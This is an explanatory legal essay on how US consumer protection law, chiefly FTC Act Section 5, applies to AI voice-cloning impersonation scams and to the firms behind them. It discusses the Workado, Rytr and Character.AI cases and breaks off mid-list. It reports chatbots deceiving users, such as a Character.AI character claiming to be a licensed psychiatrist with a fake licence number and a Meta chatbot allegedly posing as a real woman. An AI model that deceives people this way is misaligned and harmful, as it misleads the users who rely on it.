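# Applying unfair and deceptive practices law to generative AI impersonation

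## How an AI impersonation scam works and what the law asks about it

In an impersonation scam, a criminal commits fraud by posing as someone the victim trusts, such as a bank, government office, celebrity or family member. These scams are older than generative AI (software that produces text, speech, images or video on request), but the technology lets criminals copy a particular person's voice or face from a short recording or a photograph. In the United States, these scams fall under unfair and deceptive practices law, the part of consumer protection law that forbids misleading or unfairly harmful business conduct. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal version, Section 5 of the FTC Act, and the states have their own versions. India deals with similar conduct under its Consumer Protection Act 2019.

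The scammer clearly breaks these laws. But scammers are often abroad or impossible to identify, so regulators ask whether the same laws apply to the firms whose products and services the scammers used. The answer depends largely on which firm it is and what it did.

### From a voice sample to a payment

Suppose a scammer wants to pose as a woman's grandson and beg her for bail money. The scammer first needs a recording of the grandson's voice, and a clip he posted online will do. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted attacks, reports that an attacker can clone a voice from less than 30 seconds of audio. According to *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025), one neural network, the encoder, reduces the voice to a representation of its tone, accent and cadence, and a second, the decoder, applies that representation to new text. The scammer types a sentence and the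 software speaks it in the grandson's voice.

The firm that sells the cloning product is a toolmaker, a firm whose product has a narrow use such as cloning a voice or turning a photograph into a talking video. Its product may rely on a developer, a firm that trains a general-purpose AI model and offers or releases it for others to build on. The scammer may also get the script directly from a developer's chatbot. PPC Land, a trade news site that summarised the FBI's findings on AI and fraud, describes scammers using chat generators for fake romantic profiles and emails in the style of a company's chief executive.

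Then the scammer has to reach the victim. The two main routes are phone calls, which run over a telephone carrier or an internet calling service, and platforms, which carry other people's posts and advertisements and may target and promote them. The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher than in 2020* (2026) shows how much the platform route has grown. The FBI has warned of scammers who pose as its own complaint staff, using AI-generated promotional videos and imitation websites.

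The grandmother may not notice that the voice is fake. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* reports an experiment in which listeners recognised an AI-generated voice as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time and mistook a clone for the real person about 80 per cent of the time. Unlike the grandmother, those listeners were not hearing a relative who sounded frightened, and they had no reason to hurry.

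The last company involved is the payment company, which may be a bank, a transfer service, a card network or a cryptocurrency exchange. The Spokesman-Review, in *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, reported that bank payments accounted for the largest total losses, followed by cryptocurrency, although credit cards appeared in more reports. Some of the costliest impersonation scams begin with a fake security alert, often one that appears to come from a bank, and the victim then moves money to "protect" it. The FTC (2026) notes that the loss in these cases is often limited only by the victim's available funds. The money can then move across borders. In 2019 scammers used a cloned voice of a German chief executive to take $243,000 from a British energy subsidiary, and the payment reached Mexico through a Hungarian shell account.

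The FTC cannot bring a Section 5 case against every firm on this path. Section 5, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, exempts banks, savings and loan institutions, federal credit unions and common carriers, which traditionally include telephone companies. A payment company that is not a bank has no such exemption. Most of the legal argument, though, concerns the developer, the toolmaker and the platform.

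### What the loss figures can and cannot show

Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure. The FTC (2026) received more than a million reports of such scams that year, making them the most common kind of fraud in its records. Business impersonators took nearly $1 billion of the total, with bank impersonators taking the most, and government impersonators took about $920 million.

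These are reported losses, and most victims do not report. In testimony to Congress, the FTC estimated that all fraud in 2024 may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion, compared with a little over $12 billion in reported losses. The higher number is an upper estimate and depends heavily on assumptions about which losses go unreported.

The imposter figures also do not show how many of the scams used AI. They record whom the scammer pretended to be, and a victim who believed a cloned voice was real has no reason to report that software produced it. The figures alone do not support attributing the near-tripling since 2020 to voice cloning. Reports of government imposters rose 40 per cent in 2025, and the FTC attributes part of that rise to text messages about unpaid road tolls, which do not require a cloned voice.

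The closest thing to a count of AI scams is in the FBI Internet Crime Complaint Center's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which lists 22,364 AI-related complaints and $893 million in losses, out of $20.9 billion for all internet crime. According to PPC Land, analysts labeled a complaint AI-related only if the person filing it mentioned AI, so the count misses everyone who never suspected a fake and presumably includes some who wrongly suspected one. Investment fraud made up $632 million of the AI losses. "Distress" scams, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble, made up just over $5 million. Either these calls are much rarer than the publicity about them suggests, or most victims still attribute the voice to a human mimic or a bad phone connection.

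### An invented example

The example used throughout is invented because no public case contains all the facts that the different legal theories need. A toolmaker sells a voice-cloning product to 200,000 subscribers at $10 a month, for $2 million a month in revenue. Forty of the subscribers, or one in 5,000, are scammers, who together pay $400 a month.

The forty scammers use the product to defraud 300 people of $9,000 each, a total of $2.7 million. Of the victims, 180 thought they were speaking to an officer of their bank and lost a total of $1.62 million. The other 120 thought they were speaking to a relative and lost $1.08 million. The toolmaker had received 25 complaints of misuse. The scammers also bought advertisements on a platform, and these advertisements showed a cloned celebrity. The example includes no separate loss figure for them.

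The two groups of victims lost the same amount per person, but the law treats the two kinds of impersonation differently. The FTC's Impersonation Rule, in force since April 2024, covers posing as a business or a government body. An FTC proposal from February 2024 would have extended it to posing as an individual.

The example's $9,000 loss is serious but by no means extreme. According to Quartz (2026), roughly four in five people who reported an imposter scam in 2025 had lost nothing. The other 200,000 or so lost $3.5 billion in total, an average of about $17,500, though a small number of very large losses raise that average and the typical victim loses much less. The example's 120 fake-relative victims seem like a lot for a single product, since their losses equal about a fifth of what the FBI recorded for distress scams nationwide.

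### Cases and rules

The FTC is a federal agency that protects competition and consumers. It can demand documents and testimony, bring proceedings and write rules. Its powers are civil, so it can seek orders, refunds and penalties but cannot jail anyone.

A case concerns what a particular defendant has already done. The FTC (2025) describes two routes in its overview of its authority. In the administrative route, the agency issues a complaint, an administrative law judge hears the evidence, and the commissioners decide any appeal and may order the defendant to stop. A defendant who loses can appeal to a federal court of appeals. In the judicial route, the agency asks a federal district court for an injunction. In both routes, the question is whether the defendant's conduct was unfair or deceptive under the general words of Section 5.

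An FTC rule applies to everyone and covers future conduct. It defines an unfair or deceptive practice "with specificity". Before starting a rulemaking, the FTC must have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent, and during the process it must offer informal hearings with limited cross-examination. This takes years. Once a rule is in place, anyone who breaks it with actual knowledge, or with knowledge fairly implied by the circumstances, owes a civil penalty for each violation. Anyone who breaks it is also liable for the injury to consumers, whatever they knew. Without a rule, a first violation of Section 5 ordinarily brings no civil penalty. To win refunds through the administrative route, the FTC must finish its case, wait for any appeals to end, and then file a second suit showing that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

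### Deception, element by element

The FTC's working definition of deception comes from its *Policy Statement on Deception* (FTC, 1983), a letter to the chairman of a House committee that summarized the decided cases in three elements.

Deception requires a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. When a scammer claims to work for the victim's bank, the representation is express. When a scammer poses as a relative, the cloned voice is itself a representation, even before the caller gives a name. The agency judges the whole encounter, or, in the words of a decision it quoted, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". It need not prove that anyone was deceived, so failed calls also count against the scammer.

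The agency next considers the message from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the speaker targets a particular group, such as the elderly, whom the statement gives as an example, the test is the effect on an ordinary member of that group. A scammer who calls only people over 75 therefore can't defend the calls by arguing that a younger person would have hung up. A seller is not responsible for every foolish reading, and the FTC's own example is a customer who thinks that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But the FTC presumes that a reading is reasonable if the speaker intended it. Small print is also a weak defence. An "AI-generated" label in the corner of the celebrity advertisement would not necessarily correct the impression that the celebrity had endorsed something.

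Finally, the representation must be material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's conduct or decision about a product or service. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it treats materiality and injury as the same concept, since a consumer who would have chosen differently without the deception has been harmed. The bank call easily meets this test. The fake relative fits less neatly because the 1983 Policy Statement on Deception is framed around sellers and buyers, and a grandmother who sends bail money is not buying anything. The likely reply is that Section 5 itself covers acts "in or affecting commerce" and does not require a sale.

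None of the three elements requires intent to deceive. Evidence of intent can help the FTC prove them, for example by showing what a message meant, but the agency can win without it. This could matter a great deal to a company that made a misleading statement in good faith, though it hardly matters in a case against the scammer.

### Unfairness, element by element

Unfairness, unlike deception, does not require a misleading message, so it can apply to a firm that never communicated with the victim. The FTC set out its approach to unfairness in a December 1980 letter to two senators, and Congress added a version of the test to the FTC Act in 1994 (15 U.S.C. § 45(n)). Under that section, the FTC may call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause "substantial injury to consumers", consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not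 outweigh it. The agency may treat established public policy as evidence, but not as the main basis for a finding.

Substantial injury is usually financial. A small harm to many people can qualify, and so can a significant risk of concrete harm. Emotional harm ordinarily does not, so in the example the case for substantial injury rests mainly on the $9,000, and the grandmother's terror adds little.

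Whether she could reasonably have avoided the loss is more contestable. She could have hung up and rung her grandson. The 1980 letter deals with a version of this point in a footnote: consumers can in some sense avoid any injury, for instance by hiring experts to test every product, but such precautions may cost too much to be practicable. A return call is free, but people check when they have doubts, and someone who recognises the voice has none. This could change as warnings spread. In June 2026 the FTC and its partners, among them the American Bankers Association, Google and Microsoft, ran a campaign called Never Ever about things that real banks and agencies never do. A defendant might one day cite such campaigns as proof that consumers knew how to protect themselves, though this argument would work better in a case about a fake bank officer than in one about a fake relative.

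The weighing of benefits includes the wider burdens of a remedy, such as paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate. This step is trivial against a scammer, because a fraudulent call benefits only the caller. It is harder for a voice-cloning product with 199,960 honest subscribers, who benefit from using it.

### The scammer's own liability

The forty scammers' conduct meets these tests with almost no room for argument. They lied about who they were, their victims paid because of the lie, and 300 people lost $2.7 million. In principle, operating from abroad is no defence either. Since 2006, Section 5 has expressly covered acts in foreign commerce that cause reasonably foreseeable injury within the United States or involve material conduct there. That provision expires on 30 September 2027 unless Congress renews it.

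The hard part is enforcement, because the FTC needs a defendant it can name and serve, and who still has money. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment scams to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour, so the person on the phone may be a victim too. Much call-centre fraud against Americans is based in India, where the FBI and Indian police have made more than 475 arrests in 27 joint operations since 2022. One of these operations, in Noida in December 2025, led to six arrests over a network that had cheated more than 600 Americans, with victims reporting losses of more than $48.7 million. These arrests are progress, but criminal investigations like these are slow and depend on a willing foreign government.

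Getting the money back depends on speed. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team froze 58 per cent of the $1.16 billion in transfers it tried to stop. Those transfers were a small part of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

The FTC's own record is narrower. Since the Impersonation Rule took effect, the agency has brought a dozen actions under it and obtained more than $70 million for consumers, about 2 per cent of the imposter losses people reported in 2025 alone. The defendants it lists for 2025 are named businesses, several in health insurance or debt relief, and an investigator can find them through their sales. The forty scammers in the example sell nothing under their own names, so the best surviving record of who they are may be their accounts with the toolmaker.

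## When the AI company itself makes the false claim

The toolmaker is easier to pursue than the forty scammers because it has a name, an office and a steady income, but it didn't make the calls. The simplest way around this problem is to look for false claims the toolmaker made itself. If a company misleads consumers about its own product, the three elements of deception apply to it directly, and a regulator need not show that it helped a scammer or even knew of one.

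### Promises about safeguards

Suppose the toolmaker's website promises that it clones a voice only with the speaker's consent, but the only check is a box that subscribers tick, and all forty scammers tick it. The promise is a false express claim by the company itself, and the presumption that express claims are material seems right here. A narrator deciding whether to upload an hour of recordings cares a good deal whether strangers can clone that voice, and so does a business choosing a supplier. The FTC could bring this case even if no scam had taken place.

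Whether a claim is deceptive depends largely on its wording. "Users must confirm that they have consent" would be literally true of a company that only has users tick a box, so the FTC would have to argue that ordinary readers take it to mean that somebody checks. "The most trusted name in voice" is probably safe, because under its 1983 policy statement the FTC generally does not pursue obvious puffery that consumers do not take seriously.

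The closest lawsuits concern chatbots. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, presented her suit as a case about deceiving consumers over the product's safety (*Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*). According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that ChatGPT reinforces users' delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violent attacks, while OpenAI calls it safe. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the complaints, which the same counsel prepared, so the eight suits are not independent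 findings.

Kentucky had made a similar claim on 8 January 2026, when it sued Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI chatbot service. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called it the first chatbot harm case from any state. The suit rests partly on the Kentucky Consumer Protection Act, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Kentucky alleges that the company marketed the service as safe for young users while exposing them to sexual content and self-harm material. According to State AG Report, it also alleges that the company misled parents about the risks and had no effective age checks or content filters. The state is seeking $2,000 for each willful violation. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), published in December, reported no court ruling in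 the materials its writers had reviewed.

These cases are harder than one against the toolmaker would be, because "safe" is a vague word. A state must establish what a reasonable user takes it to mean before proving the claim false, but whether a company checks for consent is a yes-or-no question.

### Accuracy claims for AI detectors

The FTC's case against Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, involved a numerical claim about accuracy. Workado sold a tool that classified text as human-written or AI-written, mainly to advertisers, marketers, students and other writers. For about a year it charged $49 a month for unlimited use. Its website advertised 98.3 per cent accuracy and described the detector as trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

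In the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company used a free model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis. The students had trained it only on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Their published test results show that the 98.3 per cent figure came from academic text. On a mixture of non-academic human and AI writing, the model's best overall accuracy was 74.5 per cent, and it recognised only 53.2 per cent of the AI-written text. Workado ran no tests of its own on the marketing copy its customers submitted.

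The last two percentages measure different things, but the FTC's press release conflated them by giving 53 per cent as the accuracy rate on general-purpose content. If half the test passages were AI-written, and if both figures come from the same test, the model must have classified about 96 per cent of the human passages correctly. So it seldom labelled human writing as AI-written, but it missed nearly half of the AI-written passages. Christopher Mufarrige, who directs the agency's Bureau of Consumer Protection, compared the product to a coin toss. That comparison is fair for a customer who wants to catch AI text, but it overstates a student's risk of being falsely accused.

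The claim mattered to buyers because they buy a detector for its accuracy. The FTC alleged in the alternative that the claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked adequate evidence for it when it made it. The second allegation matters to toolmakers because most of them build on somebody else's model. A firm that repeats a developer's test result for a use the developer never tested is responsible for the claim, even if it copied the number in good faith.

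The case ended in a settlement, which the commissioners approved 3-0. According to the FTC, the final order bars Workado from advertising the effectiveness of any AI detection product unless the claim is not misleading and the company already has competent and reliable evidence for it. Workado must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and send the agency compliance reports. The proposed order, in the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), covered detectors of images and video as well as text and was to last 20 years, with some exceptions. It required no payment, but each violation of a final order can cost a company up to $53,088.

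A false claim about a detector is also the kind most likely to affect the victim of an impersonation scam directly. If the grandmother had paid for an app advertised as detecting cloned voices 98 per cent of the time, and the app had labelled the call genuine, she would have read the false claim herself and relied on it when she sent the $9,000.

### Chatbots that claim to be human or licensed

A chatbot can make a false statement in conversation that appears nowhere in the company's advertising, and the company may not know of it until someone complains.

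Pennsylvania's case against Character Technologies is an unusually detailed example. The company's Character.AI service lets users create characters for other users to talk to. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May, a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and picked a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. The chatbot raised depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it answered that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It then claimed to have a medical degree from Imperial College London and a Pennsylvania licence, and gave an invalid licence number. By mid-April, users had exchanged about 45,500 messages or other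 interactions with Emilie.

The State Board of Medicine brought this suit under the Medical Practice Act, which is not a consumer protection law. The Act forbids people without a licence from presenting themselves as doctors, and the board need not show that anyone was harmed. The state sought a preliminary injunction, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*. Character Technologies contends, according to the law firm Dechert, that its characters are fictional and meant for roleplay, and that every chat carries prominent disclaimers.

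Under a deception theory the disclaimer would matter more, because the test is what a reasonable user would believe. Someone chatting with a pirate character knows it is fiction. But the investigator asked directly about a licence, as a person would to find out whether the chatbot was still role-playing, and the chatbot gave a specific false number. A general notice that characters are fictional does not clearly correct that. The claim is almost certainly material, because people follow medical advice largely because of who gives it.

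It is less clear who counts as the speaker. A user created Emilie, but the company's model generated what the chatbot told the investigator, on a service the company sells subscriptions to for $9.99 a month. In the grandmother's call, by contrast, the scammer wrote the script for the cloned voice. Whether free speech protection covers a chatbot's output is a separate dispute, and it could decide these cases.

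A year earlier, in June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) and its allies requested an investigation of Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, alleging that "therapy bots" on both services falsely claimed licences, experience and confidentiality. The confidentiality claim deserves more attention than it has had, because a user who believes it may disclose things that the company then stores.

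Meta's best-known case involves a chatbot's claim to be human. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to Meta, Character Technologies and eleven other companies, according to the Connecticut Attorney General. Morristown Minute, a local news site, reports that one incident in the letter involved a Facebook Messenger chatbot that allegedly convinced a man named Wongbandue that it was a real woman and invited him to a nonexistent address in New York City. If the account is accurate, this is clear deception, and the truth would have mattered very much to a reasonable person in his position. However, the letter only asked for safeguards and was not binding. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general had sent an earlier letter to chatbot companies. 404 Media also reported that senators had demanded answers from Meta and that a digital rights group had filed a complaint with the FTC.

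The states have gone further against Character.AI. Several opened an investigation after a 2024 wrongful death lawsuit, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reported that the investigation had identified potential consumer protection and privacy violations. The announcement also describes characters that present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors. Kentucky alleges the same and adds that such characters gave minors mental health advice.

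Character Technologies' bankruptcy may leave even a state that wins with little to collect. The company filed for Chapter 11 protection on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and forty attorneys general filed a notice in the case two days later. In November, 42 attorneys general opposed a plan to sell the platform along with the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). On 2 December the company named a buyer for the platform, with a bid worth over $32 million, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A court hearing was still to come that month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in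 bankruptcy auction* (2026). The Illinois Attorney General warned that a new owner could reverse the limits on minors that the company had adopted voluntarily.

### When silence misleads

A company can also mislead by omission, usually with a half-truth. This is a statement that creates a false impression because it leaves out a qualification. Mufarrige (2026), in *Prepared Remarks for "Advertising Day on the Hill"*, cites *FTC v. Corpay*, a recent case in which a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against a company that advertised a fuel discount without adequately disclosing that customers were not guaranteed to get it.

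Complete silence is harder to challenge as deceptive. The leading decision is the FTC's *International Harvester* (1984), about tractors that could on rare occasions spray hot fuel at the driver. The manufacturer knew of the danger and gave no adequate warning. The commissioners accepted that selling a product can imply that it is reasonably fit for its purpose, so silence about a serious defect may amount to a false claim. But because the accidents were so rare, they found the tractors still fit for use and held the company liable for unfairness rather than deception.

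The toolmaker in the example had received 25 complaints of misuse. If its website promises to act on every report but nobody has opened the complaints, the promise is false. If the website calls the product "safe for families" and omits the complaints, that is arguably a half-truth, and the FTC would have a reasonable case. If the website advertises only natural-sounding voices for $10 a month, the deception theory probably fails, because the product does what the buyer expects. Misuse by one subscriber in 5,000 does not make it unfit for the rest, most of whom would still buy it if they knew about the misuse.

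The answer might change if the misuse hurt the subscribers themselves. If scammers were cloning voices that honest customers had uploaded, the toolmaker would be hiding a risk its product posed to paying customers, which is much closer to the hidden defect case.

Tennessee put a broader version of the argument to a jury in July 2026. Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury* reports that the state's attorney general argued that Meta's own research had revealed harm to teenagers' mental health and that the public "warning never came". The theory depends on what the company knew, so the 25 complaints look useful. But Meta allegedly failed to tell its own users about harm from its product, while the toolmaker's silence concerns people who have never used its product.

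### The victim who never read the promise

The grandmother never visited the toolmaker's website, so she did not rely on its consent promise. If that promise was false, it deceived the subscribers, who each lost at most a $10 monthly fee. The 300 victims lost $2.7 million because of the scammers' lies. Proving that the toolmaker made a false promise therefore does not by itself make it liable for the victims' losses.

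An order like Workado's would not necessarily stop the scams either. The toolmaker could comply by deleting the sentence about consent and keep selling to the same forty scammers. The theory falls most heavily on firms that make specific promises and break them, so a cautious lawyer has some reason to advise making none. Business customers may want such promises in writing before they buy, but a company selling a $10 product to the general public can do without them.

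The FTC is still most likely to use this theory. Mufarrige told advertisers in May 2026 that the agency would not "focus on novel applications of the law", and false advertising is among the most familiar violations it handles. If the company that supplied the voice tool made no promises, a regulator can hold it liable for deception only by attributing the scammers' lies to it, much as the FTC once tried to do with Rytr, the seller of an AI writing tool.

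## Supplying others with the means to deceive

The FTC's theory against Rytr, known as "means and instrumentalities," is more than a century old. Under it, a firm that gives others the means to deceive consumers is itself liable for deception, even if it never deals with those consumers. The theory appeals to regulators because the toolmaker would be liable for its own violation. But the suppliers who lost the older cases had usually done something worse than sell a useful product that a few customers abused.

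### False labels, prices and scripts

In the Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Winsted Hosiery Company* (1922), a manufacturer sold underwear to shops in cartons marked "Natural Wool", "Natural Merino" or "Australian Wool". None of it was all wool, and some contained as little as ten per cent. The company argued that it had deceived no shopkeeper, because the trade understood these labels, and that it was not responsible for shopkeepers who misled their customers. The Court rejected this defence because the labels were the main reason shoppers bought cotton underwear as wool, and someone who "furnishes another with the means of consummating a fraud" is also a wrongdoer. The Court did not ask whether the company intended to deceive, though a manufacturer would almost certainly know what its underwear contained.

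That case concerned unfair competition against honest manufacturers, and later courts applied the principle to deception. In 1951 the FTC found that the C. Howard Hunt Pen Company had stamped "Iridium Tipped" on pen points that contained no iridium. On one customer's instructions, it had also stamped points with the name "Waltham", although the well-known watchmaker had no connection with them. The company challenged the FTC's order in the federal Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit. In *C. Howard Hunt Pen Co. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1952), the court wrote that whoever places the means of a fraud in another's hands "is himself guilty of a violation of the Act", and other courts have often quoted that sentence since.

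Two cases from the early 1960s concern prices. In the D.C. Circuit's *Helbros Watch Company, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1962), a manufacturer attached price tags to watches that discount stores and catalogue houses regularly sold for about half the amount shown. The court said in a footnote that the manufacturer's knowledge or intent was immaterial, but added that Helbros did know and had told the discount sellers what the watches should sell for. In the Third Circuit's *The Regina Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (1963), a maker of floor polishers and vacuum cleaners gave retailers "suggested list prices", which they printed in advertisements beside a lower sale price. Regina knew that few retailers charged the list price, but the court held that the FTC did not have to prove an intention to deceive.

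It makes sense to be strict here because the falsehood is in the label or price tag itself, and the firm that wrote it is best placed to check it. The same reasoning covers false statements that a customer reads aloud. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* (Swindle, 2000) lists examples including a firm that supplied deceptive telemarketing scripts and sample letters, and an art publisher whose misleading certificates reached buyers through retailers. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) adds pyramid schemes, in which the people at the top give false claims to recruits, who repeat them to the public.

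### Devices with one real use

Some suppliers were liable for products that contained no false statement. For decades the FTC pursued makers of punchboards and push cards. A shopper paid to push out one hidden slip of paper and won a razor or some candy if the slip had a lucky number, but otherwise got nothing. The courts held that selling goods by lottery was contrary to public policy, so a shop that used a board violated Section 5.

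The makers replied that they ran no lotteries. In the Seventh Circuit's *R. B. James and Patrick Zurla v. Federal Trade Commission* (1958), two partners who sold about $500,000 worth of boards and cards a year pointed out that they took no part in the sales to consumers. The court thought that stating this argument was enough to refute it. In the Tenth Circuit's *Gay Games, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1953), some boards carried printed instructions and others had blank spaces for the shopkeeper to fill in. The court held the maker liable for both, because the boards had no use except in lotteries.

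The courts limited the principle. The FTC's orders had covered devices "suitable for use" in merchandise lotteries, but in *U. S. Printing & Novelty Co. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1953), the D.C. Circuit replaced those words with "designed or intended to be used". A year earlier, in *Hamilton Mfg. Co. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1952), the same court had noted that the design of only some of a company's boards indicated that they were for selling merchandise. The Tenth Circuit read the order against Gay Games in the same restricted way. By 1953, the courts had decided that a supplier is responsible for what it designed a product to do, and that a mere capacity for misuse is not enough.

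The law is less clear on how much legitimate use a supplier needs to escape liability. In the Seventh Circuit case, shops had sometimes used the boards to hand out cash prizes, a use the charge did not cover. The partners still lost because selling merchandise was the boards' "primary and usual use".

### What Waltham Watch knew

The case closest to the toolmaker's is the Seventh Circuit's *Waltham Watch Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1963). The original Waltham Watch Company, founded in Massachusetts in 1849, had stopped making clocks and then watches by 1957. A new company in Chicago acquired the name and licensed it to David Singer, who imported clocks from West Germany. Singer advertised local franchises for sale and promised buyers the backing of a "famous 150-year-old company". According to the court, Singer knew his advertisements were false, and many people paid because of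 them.

The new Waltham company argued in its defence that the licence required Singer to get the company's written approval for every advertisement. The court rejected this, holding that the company "could not sit back and ignore the complaints". Singer's wife testified that they had mailed proposed advertisements to Waltham and went ahead if they heard nothing. Waltham's officers knew of many complaints about the advertisements and did nothing for months. They cancelled the licence more than two months after the FTC filed its case, by which time Singer was also behind on a royalty of fifty cents a clock.

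Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, relies on this decision to argue that knowledge is what makes a supplier of an otherwise neutral thing liable. That is a fair reading of the facts, but the judges stated the rule without a knowledge requirement and cited the complaints to explain why Waltham's excuse failed. They did not have to decide whether Waltham would have been liable if nobody had complained.

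### Shell and the problem of whose lie it was

In January 2000 the commissioners disagreed about how far the theory could go. Shell sold an ingredient called Vektron to makers of fuel additives. It reported in its promotional material that after 5,000 miles on treated petrol, a car gained 32 feet, about two car lengths, when accelerating from 15 to 70 miles per hour. Two customers, Castrol and the maker of Slick 50, put the 32-foot claim on their own packaging, though their products contained varying amounts of Vektron. Many such products treated a single tank of petrol, enough for roughly 300 miles.

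The majority approved a settlement with Shell. In *Public Statement of Chairman Pitofsky, Commissioner Anthony and Commissioner Thompson* (2000), they said that Shell had actively encouraged its customers to repeat the claims. They held that the originator of a false statement is liable if it passes the statement on "with knowledge or reason to expect" that consumers may possibly be deceived.

Swindle dissented on a point that matters more for AI tools than for fuel. He argued that a firm can be primarily liable only for its own misrepresentations, including those it makes through somebody else. In his view, a firm that helps another to lie is at most an aider and abettor, which the FTC might have no power to pursue. He cited *Central Bank of Denver*, in which the Supreme Court refused in 1994 to let private investors sue those who had merely aided a securities fraud. He thought that Shell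 had told its customers to make their own assessment, and that the customers had paid for tests of their own products and made the false claims themselves.

If Swindle was right, Section 5's ban on deception does not reach a toolmaker that says nothing false, even if it knows about a scam. The case law does not settle the question. The courts in the punchboard cases spoke openly of aiding and abetting, but the FTC has since called the theory a form of direct liability. Ferguson conceded that the doctrine gets less coherent on close inspection.

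### The case against Rytr

Rytr's writing assistant had 43 "use cases", including emails, blog posts and song lyrics. In April 2021 Rytr added one called "Testimonial & Review". A user entered a product title or some keywords, chose a tone and a level of creativity, and received up to three draft reviews. A subscription covering every use case cost $9 a month for 100,000 characters or $29 for unlimited text.

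On 25 September 2024 the FTC announced a complaint against Rytr together with a settlement. The complaint had two counts, according to the FTC's summary in the Federal Register (2024). The means and instrumentalities count alleged that Rytr had given subscribers the means to write false reviews. Its drafts contained specific details that the user had never entered, so they would "almost certainly be false" for anyone who posted them. The unfairness count alleged that it was an unfair practice to offer a service intended to produce unlimited reviews quickly. The FTC said that the feature had little or no legitimate use, and that honest businesses lose sales to competitors who post fakes. *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*, a legal commentary, described the first count as unusual.

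The best evidence was the number of drafts that some subscribers generated. According to *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024), the FTC alleged that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 draft reviews, 114 more than 1,000, and 630 more than 100. Even if every request yielded three versions, each of the 24 heaviest users asked for a review more than 3,300 times, and no ordinary shopper has that many purchases to review. The FTC did not allege that anyone had published any of these drafts.

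Both dissenters relied on that gap. Holyoak addressed the unfairness count. She argued that without a posted review any injury was speculative, and that the majority had assumed every user pasted in a draft without reading it. She also thought the benefits were obvious, since a drafting aid saves time and may remind people of things worth mentioning. Her example was a dog owner whose draft review of a shampoo mentions shedding, which reminds the owner that the dog's shedding has got worse. Her argument is strong on injury but weaker on benefits, because it doesn't explain the subscribers with 10,000 drafts. She acknowledged in a footnote that some of the high-volume examples in the complaint, apparently including a business, "seem likely to have been fake if used".

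Ferguson objected to the deception count, arguing that Rytr had said nothing false, that its tool was neither mislabelled like the underwear nor single-purpose like a punchboard, and that the FTC had not alleged that the company knew of any fraud. He also thought the agency was acting against a new technology too early, and raised free speech concerns.

The commissioners finalised the settlement on 16 December 2024 by three votes to two. The FTC's *Decision and Order* barred Rytr for 20 years from selling any service "dedicated to" or promoted as generating consumer reviews or testimonials. It required no payment, and Rytr, which had already dropped the feature, neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Holyoak considered the ban excessive because it covered every review service, not just deceptive ones. But the order did not cover the general writing assistant, which a subscriber could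 presumably still ask for a review.

### Why the FTC set the order aside

On 22 December 2025 the FTC withdrew the order in full. Its only two commissioners at the time, Ferguson and Mark Meador, both voted in favour. The law firm Hogan Lovells called the move rare in the title of its commentary, *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. The agency may reopen an order if the facts or the law have changed or if the public interest requires it, and here it relied on the public interest. Normally it would first have to let the company object, but Rytr agreed to the withdrawal and waived that right.

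The legal reasoning is in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*. On means and instrumentalities, the two commissioners wrote that courts and the agency have accepted the theory in at least three situations:

- A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, and they use it to deceive consumers.
- A supplier provides a product or service that is inherently deceptive.
- A supplier "knows, or has reason to know", that the person receiving the product or service will use it to violate Section 5.

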